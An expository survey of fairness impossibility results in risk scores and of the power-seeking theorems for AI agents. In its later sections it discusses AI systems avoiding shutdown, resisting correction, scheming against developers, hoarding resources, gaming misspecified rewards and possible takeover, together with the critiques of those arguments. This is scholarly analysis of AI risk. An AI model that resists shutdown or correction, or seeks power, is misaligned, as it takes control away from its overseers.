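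This invented example shows how the method works for two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Positives among flagged people | 35 of 50 | 28 of 46 |
| Score of flagged people | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Positives among unflagged people | 15 of 50 | 12 of 54 |
| Score of unflagged people | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| FPR | 15 of 50 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| FNR | 15 of 50 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

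In each group, every score equals the share of positives among the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated within groups. If a judge flags everyone who scores above 0.5, regardless of group, the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate.

The example is consistent with both 2016 theorems. The PPVs are 70% and 61%, so the tool lacks the predictive parity that Chouldechova's theorem requires. The negatives have average scores of 0.42 in group A and 0.34 in group B, so it also lacks the balance that the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires. The method works because a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a cutoff, as Chouldechova noted when she revised her paper.

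Reich and Vijaykumar proved that such scores exist exactly when, in every group, the share of positives is at least as high as the cutoff among flagged people and below it among unflagged people. A cutoff of 0.65 would rule out the decisions in the example, because only 61% of the flagged people in group B are positives. The conditions are easier to meet with better information about individuals and harder to meet with an extreme cutoff, which may leave no option except to flag everyone or no one.

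They applied the method to the Broward data and reported that it eliminated the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. So the disparity that ProPublica found was not an inevitable result of calibration alone.

They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether American adults paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. In the survey, 11% of people with no more than a high school education missed a payment, compared with 7% of people with more education. Here Reich and Vijaykumar equalized only one error rate, the share of reliable payers whom the lender turns down:

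| | Reliable payers approved, more education | Reliable payers approved, less education | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Equal approval of reliable payers, with calibration | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Scores without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Treating reliable payers equally raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive data, a common approach to fairness, was worse for the lender and for reliable payers in both groups. But equal treatment also reduced approvals among reliable payers with more education, and the lender still approved 30% of unreliable payers with more education and 34% of those with less.

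### The price of a purpose-built score

An ordinary calibrated score does not have this property. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The score was calibrated by construction, but no shared cutoff closed the gap in error rates. Using a different cutoff for each group could equalize the error rates.

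Reich and Vijaykumar avoid separate cutoffs by changing the scores. Their method adjusts each group's scores separately and partly at random, so two people in the same group with identical records can receive different scores. Pleiss and colleagues used a similar method, replacing randomly chosen scores with the group's base rate, but Reich and Vijaykumar look for the smallest loss of accuracy that produces the decisions they want. Because the adjustment differs by group, a tool for American courts would have to use race, which raises the constitutional problem that Davy described in Pennsylvania.

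The scores also work only at the cutoff they were designed for. If a stricter judge in the invented example flagged only people above 0.65, she would flag half of group A and nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that covers a range of cutoffs, but it is less accurate and harder to achieve. They also acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal, so the scores are more informative for one group than for the other.

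Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, keep predictive values equal instead, requiring the share of positives to match across groups among both flagged and unflagged people. A single cutoff generally fails to achieve this, even with perfectly calibrated scores. Their method uses some randomness to find the most accurate decisions that meet the requirement. It can also find the decisions that come closest to equal error rates, and they report that these often perform almost as well.

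The remaining gap can still be large, because the two shares and the base rate determine how many people the tool must flag. Suppose that in each group, 70% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend. With the Broward base rates, the tool must flag 63% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, which gives false positive rates of 39% and 19%. A designer can choose different shares, but those shares and the base rates then determine each group's error rates.

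### When people respond to the tool

The methods so far take base rates as given, but a tool can change base rates if people know how it will classify them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law. Complying is more burdensome for some people than for others. An imperfect tool then uses evidence about each person to make a favourable or unfavourable decision, such as whether to order an audit.

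Suppose the tool gives a favourable decision to 80% of people who comply and 30% of those who don't. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If that decision is worth $1,000, complying is worthwhile for anyone who can do it for less than $500. Raising the value to $2,000 would make it worthwhile for anyone who can do it for less than $1,000, so whoever sets the reward also influences the base rate.

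Penn and Patty use this to satisfy predictive parity and error-rate balance together. They first add randomness to the decisions until both error rates match across groups. They then set a separate reward for each group so that the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so the 2016 theorems no longer rule out satisfying both criteria. They prove that this is always possible in their model without discouraging compliance in either group, even if the evidence about one group is less reliable. In 2024, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun had similarly proposed policies that change base rates over time.

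The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, half of group X but only 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive, and compliance is harder for Y throughout the distribution. They equalize the base rates at 50% by rewarding only members of Y, so a favourable decision is worth nothing to members of X. They could reward X too, but Y would always need a larger reward. Whenever compliance is harder for one group in this way, equal rewards cannot produce equal base rates.

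Equal rewards can equalize compliance if the groups' costs overlap differently. In a second example, X has more people with very low costs and more with very high costs, and a large enough reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, equal rewards equalize compliance only by making it a disadvantage. Every statistical measure is then equal, but compliance is 16% in both groups, whereas with no tool it would be 50% in one and 84% in the other.

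Penn and Patty present their construction as proof that a solution exists, not as a policy recommendation. To use it, an agency would need to know how compliance costs are distributed in each group and have the legal power to vary fines or benefits by group. The model also assumes that people understand the tool well enough to respond to it and want a favourable decision whether or not it is correct.

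Equalizing the base rates in an agency's records is far easier than changing behaviour, but it can leave a disparity in place. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

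The order of events also limits the result. In Penn and Patty's model, people choose how to behave before the tool judges them. The model excludes cases where the behaviour has already happened or cannot change, such as a criminal history or a medical diagnosis. Tax compliance fits the model well, but COMPAS does not, because a court scores defendants first and later learns whether they are arrested again.

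## 2019–2022: proofs that most goals favour keeping power

The power-seeking theorems started from a prediction about machines that nobody had built, whereas the fairness theorems explained a dispute over court records. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". On this view, a robot that doesn't fear death would still avoid its off switch if it had a task that it couldn't finish while off.

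Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, thought this worry came from attributing human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues tried to settle the question by working out what an agent would do if it had no drives and just earned as much reward as its environment allows.

### Measuring power

They used a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. The model also has a reward function and a discount rate between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.5, a reward next turn is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward the turn after that is worth a quarter. As the rate approaches 1, the agent's long-run average reward outweighs anything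 it collects on the way.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a room, where it can settle either by the window or at the charging dock. All three outcomes are permanent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per turn that an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a state *s* and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1, the formula is

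POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The total would grow without limit as *γ* approached 1, so the factor in front converts it into an amount per turn.

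If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). With a discount rate close to 1, the robot's power is therefore about 3/4 at the start, 2/3 in the room and 1/2 once it has shut down. An action "seeks power" compared with another if it leads, on average, to a state with more power. Entering the room therefore seeks power compared with shutting down, even though the robot has less power in the room than it had at the start. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that, at a discount rate of 1, the most an agent can expect from any action is to keep the power it already has.

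The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some lottery ticket would make you rich, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They suggest an alternative that averages over the best policies the agent knows. Under this alternative, a state with fewer options can give more power if those options are easier to find.

### Counting the arrangements

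Any such average depends on which reward functions it includes. If the only one included rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing which to include by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

In the robot's case, let the three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and let the robot maximize its average reward. The start state and the room itself then don't matter, because the robot only passes through them. There are six arrangements:

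| Shutdown | Window | Dock | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Enter the room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six arrangements. Rearranging the rewards among all five states gives the same proportion, 80 of 120 if the rewards all differ.

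The proof pairs arrangements instead of listing them all. If shutdown is best in one arrangement, swapping its reward with the window's gives the window the highest reward, so entering the room becomes best. Different arrangements stay different after this swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours the room. The room is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is, even if the designer originally gave shutdown the highest reward.

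This pairing guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown, and "most" means no more than that in the paper. Swapping shutdown with the dock gives each arrangement that favours shutdown a second partner, so the actual ratio is two to one. Turner and colleagues suspected that such ratios hold in general, but left this for later work.

The weight the robot gives to future rewards also matters. If it counts only the next turn's reward, it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the room. When the rewards all differ, each of these two is higher in half of the 120 arrangements, so neither choice has an advantage.

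### The general theorem

An agent in a larger environment might never settle in one place. It might pace between two rooms forever, for example. Turner and colleagues therefore describe each long-run outcome by the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Their main theorem compares two sets of outcomes that the agent can reach, and requires two things:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that exchanging certain states in pairs turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger set.
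- Neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be the single best one for some reward function.

If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, in the sense above, an agent maximizing average reward does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. Without the second condition, a swap could raise the value of some third outcome enough to beat both.

The result about shutdown follows from this. If an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up in one of the others. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so if it tends not to end up there, it must also tend not to enter. The conclusion is weaker for states the agent can leave. The theorem implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot on the floor, but it may still walk across that spot.

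In Pac-Man, going left might mean immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's own scoring.

The requirement for a copy is easy to break. Suppose the room has a slippery floor. If the robot heads for the window, it ends up there 60% of the time and at the dock 40% of the time, and the odds reverse if it heads for the dock. The room no longer contains a copy of shutdown, because the robot can't be sure of reaching any one place. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the count also reverses:

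| Reward for shutdown | Best average from the room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | Shut down |
| 9 | 6.0 | Shut down |
| 0 | 9.6 | Enter the room |

Each row covers two arrangements, so shutdown is now best in four of the six. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events like this can make their condition hard to satisfy.

They also proved a result for every discount rate, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which the agent's possible paths match turn by turn. The original robot example lacks this symmetry because shutdown begins on the first turn, while the robot can't reach a final state in the room until the second. The example would meet the requirement if the robot could also stay in the middle of the room forever.

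Keeping options open can be harmless. The same result suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it rules out every future in which it is intact.

### More power without being the better choice

Power measures how well an agent can do, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives two counterexamples to the idea that this makes the theorem true by definition.

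In one example, an agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three final states, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 1, north gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and north-east is optimal for the other two-thirds. An agent that wants one of the two shared final states gains nothing from being able to reach the third, so going north would only be a detour.

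The other counterexample depends on how rewards are distributed. Going up leads to a single state where the agent stays forever. Going right leads through two further states to a choice between two final ones, and gives the agent more power at every discount rate above zero. But with a discount rate of 0.12 and a distribution in which high rewards are more common than low ones, going up is optimal about 91% of the time, according to the thesis.

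That figure appears to be wrong. At this discount rate, going up is best if its reward exceeds a weighted average of the rewards on the right, with a weight of 0.88 on the next state. The next states on both routes have the same distribution of rewards, so each route must be best about half the time. The calculation gives about 51% for the less powerful route, so the counterexample still holds, but by a small margin.

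The thesis also shows that if an agent can get from every state to every other, all states have equal power at a discount rate of 1. At that rate, a robot loses no power by shutting down if somebody always switches it back on and it can then return to what it was doing. At lower discount rates it can still lose some power, but not much if the interruption is short. For example, if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99.

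The shutdown result depends on treating shutdown as permanent. That is reasonable if developers would delete the agent or retrain it to pursue a different goal, but less reasonable if they would only pause it overnight.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Trained AI systems are rarely optimal and seldom have complete information about their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. In the paper, a decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of choosing an outcome from each of two sets, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement converts every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

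The pairing argument from the robot example then still works, because it doesn't depend on the robot being optimal. The paper also proves the ratios that Turner and colleagues had expected. If *n* rearrangements each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two produce the same result, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. For example, if going right gives an agent 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

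Many procedures qualify. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* works through four of them for a choice among three outcomes. Applied to the robot on a dry floor, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, they give these probabilities of entering the room:

| Decision procedure | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
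| Choose the lowest reward | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann: usually choose a high reward | 0.7% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Satisfice: choose at random among rewards of at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The Boltzmann procedure chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward, so it occasionally picks a worse one. Each column again covers two arrangements. The first three procedures favour the room in four of the six. The paper says the same of satisficing, but by its own numbers the satisficer favours the larger set in two arrangements and is indifferent in the other four. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because it doesn't favour shutdown in any arrangement.

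The second row shows that "seeking power" has a weak meaning here. A robot that wants the worst possible outcome also tends to stay on, as does one that picks a final state at random, because more outcomes lie outside shutdown. The theorem covers so many kinds of decision-maker because it depends on the number of outcomes on each side, not on ambition or skill.

The prediction also depends on whether rewards are attached to actions or to final outcomes. The paper's example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down is fatal. If the player chooses by comparing rewards for the actions themselves, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four as favour down, so the player tends to die. If it compares rewards for the final outcomes, it tends to go down and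 survive. Both results follow from the same theorem. To predict that an AI system will avoid shutdown, one therefore has to assume that its training can redirect it among final outcomes and not just among actions.

### From better training to more power

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that better training methods will meet its retargetability assumption more often. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No choice of rewards for the game's items could get it to leave, so it wasn't retargetable towards the rest of the game. A better algorithm might learn to explore the next three rooms. If it stayed in the first room because a key there was worth more than a sword further on, swapping the two rewards would send it after the sword.

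Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Developers want training methods that can teach a system many different tasks, and such methods are likely to be retargetable. This is a plausible reason to expect the tendency toward power-seeking to grow as AI improves. But the paper describes its analysis of the game as only partly formal, and applying the result beyond games to the real world is an extrapolation.

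The paper labels one part of that step "speculation". A highly capable trained agent might pursue goals that it represents internally, and different reward functions might instil different goals. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that tend to seek power. According to a footnote, training does not necessarily produce a system that tries to maximize reward, a point Turner has since developed. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extended the argument, under its own simplifying assumptions, to trained agents that face a choice about shutdown in a new situation.

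### What each theorem assumes

The main assumptions are as follows:

| | Theorem about optimal policies | Theorem about retargetable procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in | Need not be finite |
| Decision-maker | Maximizes average reward | May be far from optimal, but rearranging its settings must redirect it |
| Goals | Rewards for states, in every possible arrangement | Any set of settings, if the rearrangements stay within it |
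| Options | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, with no overlap with rival outcomes | Must be such that the procedure is retargetable from the smaller set to the larger |
| Counting | Every arrangement counts equally | Every allowed arrangement counts equally |

The retargetability theorem is more general, but anyone applying it has to establish more. Its authors did not see how to apply it to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe. The real world is arguably such an environment.

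Its treatment of goals is an improvement because it lets a researcher leave out reward functions that nobody would write. But leaving out functions can also make the theorem inapplicable. If a company considered only reward functions that make shutdown the best outcome whenever an operator asks for it, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another outcome would produce a function outside that set, so the theorem would no longer apply. Turner and colleagues caution, though, that even designers who aim for a good reward function may find it hard to write one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

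They also wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, and that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from anyone else. In the robot example, nobody loses anything when the robot settles by the window. In the paper, they only conjectured that agents will hoard resources at others' expense. The thesis supports this conjecture with an informal argument that an agent with $1,000,000 and two years can reach many more final states than one with $1,000 and two months.

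The 2022 paper likewise lists cases where its results would not apply or would not be worrying. An AI might share human interests, in which case people may want it to protect itself, as with a mapping robot that should avoid deactivation. Its decisions might not be retargetable, or might be retargetable only among immediate actions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it "an open empirical question" whether current systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

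The same works also contain stronger conclusions. Turner and colleagues wrote that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. In his thesis abstract, Turner suggests that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with human ones. Both statements may be true, but "very probably" treats a count of possible goals as a probability, and the theorems alone do not justify that step.

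## 2021–2026: how the power-seeking theorems were corrected, narrowed and used

By 2024, Alexander Turner was calling his two papers on the power-seeking theorems "irrelevant counting arguments". He had changed his mind about what the theorems show, first under pressure from other researchers and then on his own, though he had found no error in the proofs. Meanwhile, philosophers were asking whether the theorems would support fears of an AI catastrophe even if every assumption held, and a few researchers tried to rebuild the argument on better assumptions.

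### Early corrections

In his first public account of the work, in 2019, Turner claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. He had misinterpreted one of his results, and he amended the claim after Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed this out. About a year later he rewrote the account, adding conditions under which the claim holds and an example in which it fails.

Another critic thought readers would still overestimate the theorems, because understanding them takes about 20 formal definitions and the informal summaries left out important limits. The theorems often do not apply where chance plays a part, or where an agent can undo its actions or go round in loops.

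The slippery floor in the robot example showed that chance can break the required symmetry. The point about undoing actions is right for the theorem that compares two actions at a given moment, which requires that no third action lead to the same places. Suppose the robot can shut down, enter the room or enter a garage, and can also walk back out of the room. It can then reach the garage through the room as well as directly, so the requirement fails. But the theorem about where an agent finally ends up still applies, because settling in the room and shutting down remain different endings.

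Even the theorem about endings may not apply when there are loops. Suppose that on the left the robot must pace between two spots forever, while on the right it can settle at any one of 100 spots. The right side has far more options, but it contains no copy of the two-spot loop, so the theorem does not apply. Its conclusion still holds, because going right is best whenever the highest of the 102 rewards is on the right, which happens in 98% of arrangements. So a case is not necessarily safe just because a theorem does not cover it.

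### The wrong kind of agent

A more basic objection was that researchers should not study optimal policies at all. One researcher said an optimal policy is like a cheat sheet, not a skill, and added that computing one for the real world would take infinite computing power. The goals a network learns might also look nothing like the reward functions used to train it.

Turner at first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification. He wrote that he could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let himself be checkmated in two moves. Similarly, an AI system would not need to be perfect to notice that surviving helps it achieve most goals. Turner later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" with the objection, and that ignoring it had made his work much less useful.

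He changed his mind because, in common reinforcement learning methods, reward is a number that controls how strongly each training step changes the network. The trained system can be like the vacuum cleaner that heads for the crumbs without keeping track of reward. In that case, the policy that would earn the most reward is a poor guide to what the system will do.

Turner thinks this mistake is serious in his first paper and milder in the second. He has added disclaimers to the first, and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. But he has also defended a narrower reading, in which the theorems describe a system that plans according to goals it represents internally, such as producing as many diamonds as possible. In 2022 he still thought the second paper might apply to realistic training.

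This re-scoping leaves the mathematics unchanged but limits it to systems that plan in pursuit of internal goals. To apply it to a given AI system, someone must first find out whether that system plans in this way.

### A network that learned to add

Turner's 2024 criticism went further, because it also applies to systems with internal goals. He mainly attacked the claim that ordinary training will probably produce AI systems that scheme, meaning they pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for this claim is that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than would lead it to behave honestly. Turner thinks such a count provides almost no evidence for it.

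He gives the example of a network that learned to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 after researchers trained it on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right. Anyone who only counted functions would therefore have expected the network to fail.

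Training strongly favours some functions over others, so the share of functions with a property can be very different from the chance that training produces a function with that property. A better count would weight each function by how many of the network's parameter settings produce it. Turner thinks nobody understands networks well enough to do this for future systems.

The same objection applies to anyone who infers "the next system will probably seek power" from "most reward functions favour keeping power". The objection removes a reason to expect power-seeking without giving a reason to expect good behaviour, and Turner does not claim to give one. He also excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous, which is a large exclusion now that companies train models to work as agents. He still worries about people giving AI agents large projects to complete, competitive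 pressure to automate decisions, and misuse by governments.

### From shutdown to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems as mathematics and asks what they contribute to the case for catastrophic risk. He had raised this question by 2024 in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and discusses it more fully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026).

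His target is an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith expects aligned agents to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith supports the step about power informally, writing that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

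Thorstad replies that the argument needs more than the claim that power is useful. It must also show that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

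The theorem about shutdown does not establish the third claim. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying. Turner and colleagues had only their conjecture about hoarding resources to explain the attempt, and Thorstad doubts that the theorems support that conjecture. Disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe for them. An agent that wants to save whales also has a use for power, if power means the ability to achieve its goals.

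This objection does not refute the result about shutdown. Developers would have reason to worry about a system that resisted correction even if it did not seek to rule anyone.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next asks whether developers could easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. The agent can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

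He gives no numbers, but the robot example makes the effect easy to calculate. The robot can settle in either of two places in the room, by the window or at the dock. Suppose that Dreamland has ten states and that the robot can stay in any of them. There are now 12 possible endings, each equally likely to have the highest reward when every arrangement counts equally. The room contains two of them, so it is best in only one-sixth of arrangements:

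| Alternative to the room | Endings it offers | Share of arrangements in which the room is best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shutdown | 1 | 67% |
| Small Dreamland | 2 | 50% |
| Dreamland | 10 | 17% |
| Large Dreamland | 98 | 2% |

Dreamland also gives the robot more power, in the technical sense. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate close to 1, its power is about 10/11 in Dreamland and 2/3 in the room. The reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive now implies that most reward functions favour counting sheep forever.

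Someone who accepts this result has to admit that the threat has an easy solution. The alternative is to say that an intelligent agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them equally. Dreamland then counts as a single ending, and the room is again best in two-thirds of arrangements. But this answer gives up the rule that every arrangement of rewards counts equally. The same argument also applies to the room. If the robot doesn't care whether it sits by the window or at the dock, the room too has only one ending that matters, and its advantage over shutdown disappears.

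The count therefore depends on which states an agent would treat as different. A defender of the theorems can plausibly reply that real AI systems will care about the outside world. An agent that wants to make paperclips, for example, will not enter Dreamland, however many different states it contains. But this reply assumes something about what AI systems will want, and the count was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

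### Values that an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent, because the agent acts on the values it has. An agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutting down and no more than 2 to anything else will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those values would have kept it running.

The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this, using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping is the best option in only 6 of the 24 ways to arrange these values. Adding more crimes would shrink that share without making him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and capacity to learn rather than from a random choice among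 the arrangements.

Whether this comparison suits an AI system depends on how well training instils values. Thorstad concedes that training can go wrong. One simulated agent, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean much better.

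As an illustration, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood the instruction better than the single-minded machines in older thought experiments. It is weak evidence of how the model would act, because a model can give the right answer about an imaginary choice and still act differently during a long task with real tools.

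Thorstad concludes that researchers cannot derive strong predictions from almost no assumptions about the agents. They need to specify which kind of power they mean and explain how a system's design, learning ability and training would lead it to seek that kind.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a similar view without relying on Turner's model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are random. Under this assumption, she is no more likely to prefer one possible world than any other, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes the rest. He then asks which choices would maximize her expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

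Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but when she has three or more to choose from, some are more likely than others to be the best. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected utility usually stays near the middle and is less likely to be the highest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Gallow also proves that her chance of choosing any given act is at least 25% when there are three acts and 12.5% when there are four.

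He finds two more biases, one towards preserving her current desires and one towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving her own abilities, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The later paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

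Gallow's result is about pairs of acts, and it can mislead people who read it as a result about groups of plans. The robot can plan to shut down, sit by the window, or sit at the dock. If its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but two of the three plans begin with entering the room. The bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later reflects this pattern. He denies that it is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense, since an act can leave more choices open without protecting Sia's life or adding to her resources.

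Other critics reject Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires for different worlds are unrelated, because an agent that likes one world will probably like others that closely resemble it. In reply, Gallow asked which distribution of desires they would use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could find for testing the idea that intelligence implies nothing about goals. His question is fair, and it is just as much a problem for Turner's count, which also treats the rewards of similar states as unrelated.

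Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, citing Gallow, say the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation. They add that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a country can seek power without destroying every rival.

### What a stronger argument can recover

The 2022 theorem about retargetable decision-makers deals with the objection that real systems are not optimal, but not with Dreamland or the adding-network example, because it still relies on counting arrangements.

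The philosopher Christian Tarsney, replying to both Gallow and Thorstad, keeps the random goals but changes the definition of power. In Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that if one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to get it.

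Survival usually counts as more power in this sense. An agent that is still running can do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being switched off, or do something else. Free information also counts, since an agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices involve giving something up, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what an agent with random goals will prefer in all of them. A version of his example has four outcomes and two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents:

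| | Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

Tarsney thinks the argument becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources, the argument might predict very little. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, but he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason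 to worry.

### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to account for the effect of training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, they consider every reward function for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal and assume the agent learns one of these at random.

They take an example from the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end, and it had learned the second, which the researchers had not intended.

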